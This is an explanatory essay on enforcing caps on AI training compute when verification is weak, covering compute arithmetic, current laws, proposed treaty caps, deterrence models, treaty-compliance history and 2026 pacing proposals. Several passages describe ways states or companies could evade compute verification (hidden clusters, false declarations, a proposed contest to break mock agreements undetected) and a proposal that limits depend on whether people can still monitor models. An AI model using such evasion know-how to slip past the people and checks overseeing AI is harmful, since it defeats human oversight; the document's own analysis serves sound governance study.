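# Enforcing expert-recommended limits on AI training compute when verification is weak

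## Training-compute limits and how they are checked

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model or trains an existing one further, and its size is usually measured in total FLOP. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so developers have spent more on them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute behind the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

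A training-compute limit, or cap, is a rule that forbids any training run that uses more than a stated amount of compute. Its advocates mostly fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, and they chose compute because outsiders have the best chance of measuring it. Chips are physical objects, unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy, and large runs need thousands of chips in one place. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But AI has no international inspectorate, and it is an open question whether governments and companies would keep to a cap that experts had recommended if nobody could reliably check them.

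### How to calculate the size of a run

Seen from the hardware side, the size of a run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × running time

People usually measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", comparing other chips' speeds with that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 has a theoretical peak of nearly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a developer might get 40% of that peak, or 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

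*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes 16 H100s, which it estimates cost about $500,000, as the largest set anyone may keep outside monitored sites. At a combined 6.4×10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, 16 H100s would take about 156 million seconds, or nearly five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. About 290 H100s would reach it in a hundred days. The size of a training run depends on both the number of chips and how long they run, so a rule about only one of them does not limit it.

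The formula also leaves some choices to whoever drafts a cap. The same H100 works about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which would cut the five years to two and a half, so drafters must decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole one. They must also decide whether later rounds of training add to the original total. Some of the formula's four numbers are harder to see from outside than others. An observer might guess the number of chips from a building's size and power supply, but only the operator knows first-hand how close the chips ran to full speed and how many hours they spent on one model rather than on serving customers.

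Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the machines. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. It also reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on an export version of the H100. Dividing the total operations by the chip time gives about 3.3×10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, close to the rate assumed above. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely on DeepSeek's own statements.

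### What the law limits now

"Compute threshold" can mean two different rules. Under a cap, training runs above the threshold are illegal. Under a reporting or licensing rule, a developer who exceeds the threshold must meet requirements, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or applying for permission, and may then continue.

Existing laws require developers to report on large models, but none of the three described here limits the size of model a company can train. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.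 New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

As of early December 2026, no country or treaty appears to impose a binding cap on training compute, and none looks close to doing so. This is hard to prove, but a national cap would be difficult to miss. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. It also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and who had proposed pacing the industry, conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach. By the end of November he was still calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a post that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes.

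The closest thing to a compute cap in any legislature is a US bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own proposal, describes a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. The summary gives no FLOP figure, but Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that would change each year. It also reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause except to disable it or remove dangerous capabilities, so the bill would cap training compute at 10²⁵ operations while the pause lasted. The Senate and House versions were both in committee after the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. TechRadar's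 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, in which the size of a developer's models partly determines whether the rules apply to that developer. The draft's strongest power is a court order halting a particular model that poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

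One binding American rule includes a compute figure, but the figure measures hardware capacity rather than the total compute used in training. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that Chinese entities, or those of certain other countries, will get remote access there to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts that to roughly 760 H100s. The threshold does not depend on how long the chips are used. At the useful speed assumed above, 760 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and twice that in two.

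### The caps that experts have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a compute cap, while the other four deal with methods of checking and leave the number open. The lowest cap comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets a cap ten times higher. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, propose the same cap, the highest of the four.

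| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s that would reach the cap in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | about 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | about 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | about 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | about 290,000 |

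Koopmanschap and Barten list these caps and thresholds. The last column applies the formula above, assuming each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

People who share the same worry propose caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for a low cap, since one set too high could be catastrophic. Their cap is just below the compute used for some existing models. They estimate about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, and about 5×10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The two highest caps would restrict training far less. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, associates today's leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*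 (2026). This figure deserves some caution because it is a round number from an opponent of tight thresholds. If it is about right, a cap of 10²⁷ would hold new runs near the present size, while a cap of 10²⁴ would reduce them to a thousandth of it.

The choice of cap also depends on how long it has to last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would be gone in a little over six years, which is a reason to start with a low cap if it has to last for decades.

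The headline figures exaggerate the gap in one respect, since both proposals with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would require a licence from 10²⁵ upwards, and a licensing authority could refuse to grant one. The two proposals also differ from each other more than the table suggests. Miotti and colleagues would limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre to 10²⁰. Hardware running continuously at Aguirre's limit would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, compared with more than three years at the lower limit.

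### Who would give the advice

Nobody has a standing mandate to recommend limits on training compute, as some bodies do for fishing. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, for example, regularly advises governments around the North Atlantic on how much of each stock their fleets should catch.

Two existing expert bodies could not propose a cap on training compute without going beyond their briefs, because a cap is highly prescriptive. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, but asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments evidence on risks but also refrains from recommending policies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the new panel, described a system in which developers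 notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power confirm the notification before granting access. It did not propose a limit on how much compute a training run could use. The bill from Sanders and Casar would create a board of experts to advise the new US agency. If Congress passed it, the board might in time play the role that scientific advisers play in fishing.

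For now, "expert-recommended" means recommended by particular researchers and campaigning groups, whose proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. This weakens the comparison with fishing. When a fisheries minister sets a quota above the scientists' figure, anyone can work out by how much, because the figure is published. A government could truthfully claim to be following expert advice whether it capped training at 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

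### From advice to actual use

Suppose an advisory body existed and recommended a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP (the advised limit), but governments bargained and settled on 10²⁵ FLOP (the adopted limit). A company then reports a training run of 9×10²⁴ FLOP (its declared use) when the run took 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP (its actual use). The overrun is the excess of actual use over the adopted limit, as a percentage of that limit, which is 50% in this case. The run also used fifteen times the advised limit.

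The two failures in this invented case were that governments adopted a higher limit than experts advised and that the company made a false declaration. The company could instead have breached the limit openly by declaring the full 1.5×10²⁵ and waiting to see whether anyone would act.

Verification, meaning a check on declared use by someone other than the regulated party, directly addresses the false declaration but does much less about the other gaps. Perfect inspectors would have caught the company's lie but would not have narrowed the tenfold gap between advice and adoption. An open breach can be discovered without an inspector and requires a penalty. How much weak verification harms a cap therefore depends on which of these gaps tends to be widest in practice. AI has no record of caps that could show this, but fishing and whaling have long ones that can serve as evidence by analogy.

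Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of checking AI compute limits into three jobs: prevent forbidden work on chips in monitored data centres, make sure that newly made chips go to such centres, and find the chips that are already elsewhere, known as hidden capacity. A state looking for hidden capacity in a rival's territory would rely on national technical means, the arms-control term for observation that needs no consent, such as satellite imagery. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first of the three jobs to fail as the cap is lowered, because a small facility looks like any other building. As the last column of the table shows, a monitoring system has to detect a few hundred thousand chips under the highest caps and a few hundred under the lowest.

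People who want some restraint on AI draw different conclusions from this. Some want verification in place first, because a cap that nobody can check restrains honest developers and gives the rest an advantage. Others would adopt limits now, because they believe that an imperfectly enforced cap still restrains most developers and that inspection can improve once a rule exists. Still others would limit something other than training compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose and cut the share of their chips that goes to research on stronger models. Amodei would slow how quickly one frontier model follows another, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help to train the next, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

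## The case that a limit needs reliable verification first

People who want verification first assume only that some governments and companies would break a cap if doing so left them better off, not that most are dishonest. Whether a breach would leave them better off depends on how much they gain from it, how likely inspectors are to catch it, and what happens if they do.

### When cheating pays

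Let G be the gain from a breach that nobody detects, P the penalty for getting caught, and p the probability of getting caught. Assume for now that detection wipes out the gain. An average breach is then worth (1 − p)G − pP. Compliance is worth zero on the same scale, so the party complies only if pP is larger than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

p > G/(G + P)

To deter breaches that bring a gain of 10 and carry a penalty of 5, inspectors have to catch more than two in three. If the penalty rises to 90, they need to catch just over one in ten. A harsh penalty can make up for weak inspection, which is why tax authorities can audit a small share of returns and still deter most fraud.

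Training compute is a harder case because a government or company may believe that the first developer of a much more powerful AI would gain a decisive lead. Suppose this makes G 1,000. With a penalty of 90, inspectors would have to catch almost 92% of breaches. For a one-in-ten chance of detection to be enough again, the penalty would have to be 9,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could impose a penalty that large on a nuclear-armed state. A government that wrongly expects a decisive lead is just as tempted to breach the limit.

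Detection also may not wipe out the gain, although the calculation so far assumed that it does. Inspectors who find an illegal run halfway through can stop it, but a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide. If the party keeps the gain even when caught, a breach is worth G − pP, and the party complies only if p > G/P. Even certain detection will not deter a breach if the gain is larger than the penalty.

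| Gain | Penalty | Detection rate needed if a caught cheat loses the gain | Detection rate needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% | no rate is high enough |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 92% | no rate is high enough |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But they show that inspectors need to be quick as well as thorough, because catching a run before it finishes is worth much more than catching it afterwards.

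Even a government that intends to comply has reason to insist on checks. Suppose each of two rivals gains 4 if both keep to a cap, but a side that keeps to it loses 20 if the other secretly breaks it. An honest side should then sign only if it thinks the chance of a secret breach is below one in six. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They argue that without verification, states may be unable to reach deals that all of them want.

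Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty has the lowest of the caps described earlier, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with American companies in about six months.

### Why a good compliance record can mislead

One reply is that states mostly keep their treaties without much policing. Several legal scholars and political scientists, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, reached this conclusion in the early 1990s from the record of treaty compliance. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen events, and recommended assistance and discussion over punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but disagreed about the reason.

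Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. Downs and colleagues compare governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently than they would have without it. States comply with shallow treaties because they have little to gain from breaking them.

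The paper illustrates this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Each country can punish the other only by returning to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

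Some of the treaties they discuss fit this account. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded much more and was violated much more often. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's breaches. The agreements that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40% are harder for the theory to explain, since they required deep cuts but made no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system that would have built those weapons had collapsed, so the treaties may have required less than they seemed to. Harack and colleagues instead say that new ways of verifying missiles had made the missile treaty possible.

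If leading models now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap at that level would be shallow today, and a cap of 10²⁴ would be very deep. But the shallow cap would get deeper over time. If developers would otherwise have doubled their largest runs every six months, then after three years it would hold them to a sixty-fourth of what they would have used. Good compliance in the first year would be poor evidence that they would still comply by then.

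Downs and colleagues support enforcement more than inspection. They argue that detection matters mainly because of the response it provokes, and domestic politics kept American officials from responding effectively even to the Japanese breaches they knew about or suspected. The scholars they criticised also wanted more transparency, arguing that a state that expects to be found out has less to gain from cheating. So both sides have reason to want a cap that outsiders can check, though they would disagree about whether checking is enough.

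### Build the tools first

Supporters of verification disagree about what to do while the technology is immature. One option is to develop it before agreeing to any limit. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank Institute for Progress, comes close to this view. It followed a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development.

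An Institute for Progress paper argues that a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so an attempt to slow AI might stop it instead. With better verification tools, governments could restrict only the most dangerous work.

They recommend preparing now and leaving the decision to slow down for later, but they do not say outright that no cap should be binding until the tools exist. They also prefer a different limit to a training-compute cap. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, they would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. They write in a companion article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

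The preparation they want is mostly research. They write that, by "some optimistic measures", barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. They propose that a consortium of AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, decide what inspectors must be able to verify and pay teams to build the tools to do so. Researchers would also need hardware they are free to tamper with and break. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

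The programme would include a contest to test the verification tools against people trying to defeat them. Each team would get a small cluster, run real AI work on it and sign mock agreements with the other teams, such as a promise to run existing models but not train new ones. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. The programme's proponents concede that no contest could match the efforts of a major intelligence service.

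The consortium would then coordinate construction of a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run its own programme, modelled on the one it ran to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres abroad, because devices inside declared sites cannot detect chips elsewhere.

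It is unclear how long this would take. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after a few years of intense work. They make some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls built into chips that would resist a capable state cheating in secret, with less secure versions possible within months. They think governments could then take another one to two years to fit the controls to existing chips. Together, these two estimates imply that the strongest version would take three to seven years.

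### Inspect from the start

Scher and colleagues would use human inspectors instead of waiting for those controls. They have drafted a complete treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

Before any training run between the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and its cap of 10²⁴, the government responsible must give the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't get around the limits by using a less precise number format.

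Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of those developers have published the weights, which no treaty can recall. The draft instead sets a separate limit for existing models, banning further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using and adjusting these models but could not greatly improve them.

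To enforce these limits, the treaty would control chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and house it at a declared, monitored site. Each country would also update its register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop wherever they could not track them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

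Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Their two-year figure is shorter than the five years calculated earlier because they assume an 8-bit format and 50% use of the chips' top speed. Even so, anyone trying to break the cap with an unregistered cluster would have to run it for a long time.

Under a compute cap, researchers could still find ways to train better models with less compute, so the draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

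The United States and China would form the first executive council, which other states might join later. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. So if better algorithms made the limit too high, either country could block a lasting reduction.

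Bringing chips together strengthens deterrence because it makes a violation easier to detect and lets other states disable the chips before a run finishes, so that a cheat loses the gain. But a country that expels the inspectors is left with a great deal of computing power. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. It would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷, roughly the size of today's leading runs, which gives other governments more time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a sudden breakout but choose to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

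They acknowledge several other drawbacks. The treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead and causing losses for industry and financial markets. Inspectors could leak trade or military secrets, and a government might misuse its new powers over data centres and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse on this last point, because it could leave control of superintelligence with as few as one to ten people.

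Secrecy could be the hardest of these problems to negotiate. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. When a military refuses inspectors to protect its secrets, other states cannot easily tell whether it is hiding an illegal training run.

Scher and colleagues also outline how countries might reach such a treaty in stages, as a hypothetical scenario "rather than a recommendation". The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, research on verification and limited disclosures about chips. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance and make confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. Next they would negotiate the ban and test ways of checking it before the full treaty took effect. If governments followed this sequence, much of the verification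 work would come before the cap, as the Institute for Progress authors would prefer.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to waiting for reliable verification is that the tools may arrive too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, and nobody can be sure how long that leaves. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which would require more invasive checks. Scher and colleagues also think that governments probably have no large secret facilities yet but may build them once they see what is at stake.

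Waiting may also make the inspectors' job harder, because a verification system designed for today's training runs could be out of date by the time it is ready. Enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP now means looking for about 290 H100s. If the compute needed for a given capability continues to fall threefold a year, 11 H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model three years from now. That is below the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold, and three years is the shortest expected wait for secure chips. Efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, according to an Institute for Progress paper, in which case the number of chips needed would fall that far in less than two years.

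Supporters of verification first can reply that an unchecked cap would not solve this problem. Algorithms would keep improving unless governments also restricted research, which is even harder to monitor than chips. They can also say that verification need not be perfect to be reliable. A modest chance of detection is enough when the gain from cheating is small or the penalty is large, and the less secure tools that could be ready within months might provide that chance. The Institute for Progress paper also recognises that governments may want an agreement before the technology matures, and expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking in that case.

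This reply is more convincing for a high cap than for a low one. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require the most sacrifice and give cheats the most to gain, so weak checks would be least likely to work. Scher and colleagues want this cap and would send in inspectors immediately to enforce it, which would avoid most of the wait for technical tools. But the United States and China would first have to agree to admit each other's inspectors, which could take longer than building the tools.

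## The case for adopting limits before verification is reliable

The case for adopting limits early rests partly on a view of why governments break rules. The classic version is Chayes and Chayes's *On Compliance* (1993), which attributes most breaches to unclear wording, incapacity or the time it takes to change an industry, and few to a decision to cheat. Downs and colleagues criticised this view, but if it is right, inspectors and sanctions address only a small part of the problem, and a limit can start to work before either is ready.

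### Why governments break treaties

Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. Officials have little time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of reassessing whether it still serves their interests. Governments also negotiate the text for years, so it tends to suit the states that sign it. And most governments feel some obligation to keep legal promises. They do not claim to have measured how strong these pressures are. They think nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they treat a tendency to comply as a working assumption that helps people design better treaties.

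Unclear wording caused trouble under the ABM treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Each side had to put its early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether this complied. A compute cap would be similarly unclear in places, because two honest companies could count the compute used in the same training run differently. A body that quickly settled how to count would prevent breaches caused by such differences better than an inspector could.

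A government can fail to comply with a treaty because it lacks the ability, as happened under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to report how much of the chemicals they consumed, but four years later only about half had fully done so. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise, and the members set up a group of experts to work out how to help them. AI companies could hardly claim the same difficulty, since anyone able to train a leading model can count the operations used to train it.

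The ozone agreements are also a good precedent for adopting a limit first and improving the checks later. In 1985 governments promised little more than to cooperate on research. In 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. They agreed to the phase-out while many members were still failing to report properly.

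Chayes and Chayes also doubt that a treaty needs perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstates average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and most police forces seem to accept this. A compute cap could also work despite some violations. If compute for the largest runs would otherwise double every six months, a 50% overrun by every developer would equal about three and a half months of growth, while a hundredfold breach would equal more than three years.

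When a state seems to have broken a treaty, Chayes and Chayes recommend that the other parties demand explanations and rebut its excuses one by one. Their example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space. American officials kept raising the issue and linked it to progress on future arms agreements, until the Soviet government admitted that the radar breached the ABM treaty and agreed to remove it. The treaty stayed in force throughout.

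### Substitutes for inspection

If inspectors cannot check compliance, other pressures may still secure some of it. One is reciprocity, in which each party keeps to a limit because a breach would lead the others to abandon it. Another is reputation, since a party that breaks its word may find it harder to make other deals. In 1989 Japan accepted a ban on the ivory trade although the treaty allowed it to opt out. The United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan might also have lost the chance to host the treaty's next conference.

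Reciprocity and reputation depend on someone finding out about a breach. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that scholars often credited international institutions with supplying this information but made little effort to explain how. Inspectors supply it under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while human rights treaties rely much more on campaign groups. Reputation can therefore work without inspectors only where outsiders have another way to detect breaches.

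In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But candidates can reward only what they know about, so a company that published a strict compute limit and secretly exceeded it would get the same credit as one that complied.

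Whistleblowers could expose a company that secretly exceeds the limit. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 200 know, it is about 87%. A government that protected whistleblowers would have a good chance of hearing about a large illegal run, even without inspectors.

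The weak point is the assumption that insiders decide independently whether to report. A company can choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little, and a state can threaten them all with prison. Either approach lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once. Fewer people may also need to know in future if AI does more of the development work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes the recent acceleration in AI mainly to its growing ability to build its own successors. Insiders do sometimes speak out even when it hurts them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". But he was warning about the direction of both companies, which is easier than proving that one of them has broken a particular limit.

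Domestic law is probably the strongest substitute for verification. Once a limit is national law, prosecutors can demand records and courts can punish executives who lie about them. The political scientist Beth Simmons describes theories that attribute compliance with international rules to liberal beliefs about the rule of law. Chayes and Chayes are less sure that democracies obey treaties more faithfully than other states do, and they cite an American court ruling that Congress may denounce a treaty.

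Chayes and Chayes also describe a case in which domestic law restrained a government without reassuring its rival. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted missile defences in space, but Congress insisted that the tests stay within the traditional reading of the ABM treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked every test against detailed rules. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

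### The proposals of 2026

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with domestic law. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describe their ideas as tentative and based on about a week's work. They think the US government could already make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation", although preparation would make the limits cheaper and more effective.

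Their simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to spend all their compute on serving customers. The government could then allow some research by reserving, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check these shares. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so the auditors would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety.

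Instead of setting fixed shares, the government could make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company. A risk of exactly 1% a month would add up to about 11% in a year. They concede that these judgements are subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

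Lifland and colleagues answer the obvious objection to domestic limits, that China would catch up, by arguing that the limits would slow Chinese companies too. Those companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, and they would have less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This would slow Chinese developers only to the extent that they depend on copying, and would do little about a company that could reach the frontier by itself. Lifland and colleagues also want domestic limits to grow into international ones as early as possible.

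Amodei also begins with American companies. In his September essay, he proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei regards this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for a law.

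He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination would need government support because it could be legally difficult. Agreements with authoritarian states would be harder still. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought the most feasible agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, and that a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest. He argued that each country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War limits on missiles left both sides with a deterrent.

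By 30 November, Anthropic's CEO was asking for federal legislation built on five principles (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. A government agency or licensed auditors would test the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

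The fourth principle is the speed limit, the 60-to-90-day wait mentioned earlier. Regulators could extend it, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest a nine-month wait, which is at least three times as long as the 60-to-90-day one.

For the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, Amodei considered a compute limit but preferred limits based on capability. UA.News reports that the law could restrict the compute that companies devote to making models more capable, or forbid them to train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without matching safeguards. He would leave a regulator to set those levels. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new law.

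In the same post, Thezvi supports both measures but doubts they would bind a reluctant company, and he asks how anyone would enforce them. A developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. Companies that have admitted evaluators have not let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect intellectual property.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which society could relax as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control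 Question* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Altman and Brockman do not say who would check the safeguards, whether the limits should be law or what would happen to a company that ignored them. They complain, however, that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This makes reciprocity difficult, because a company needs to know how much restraint its rivals are showing before it can match it.

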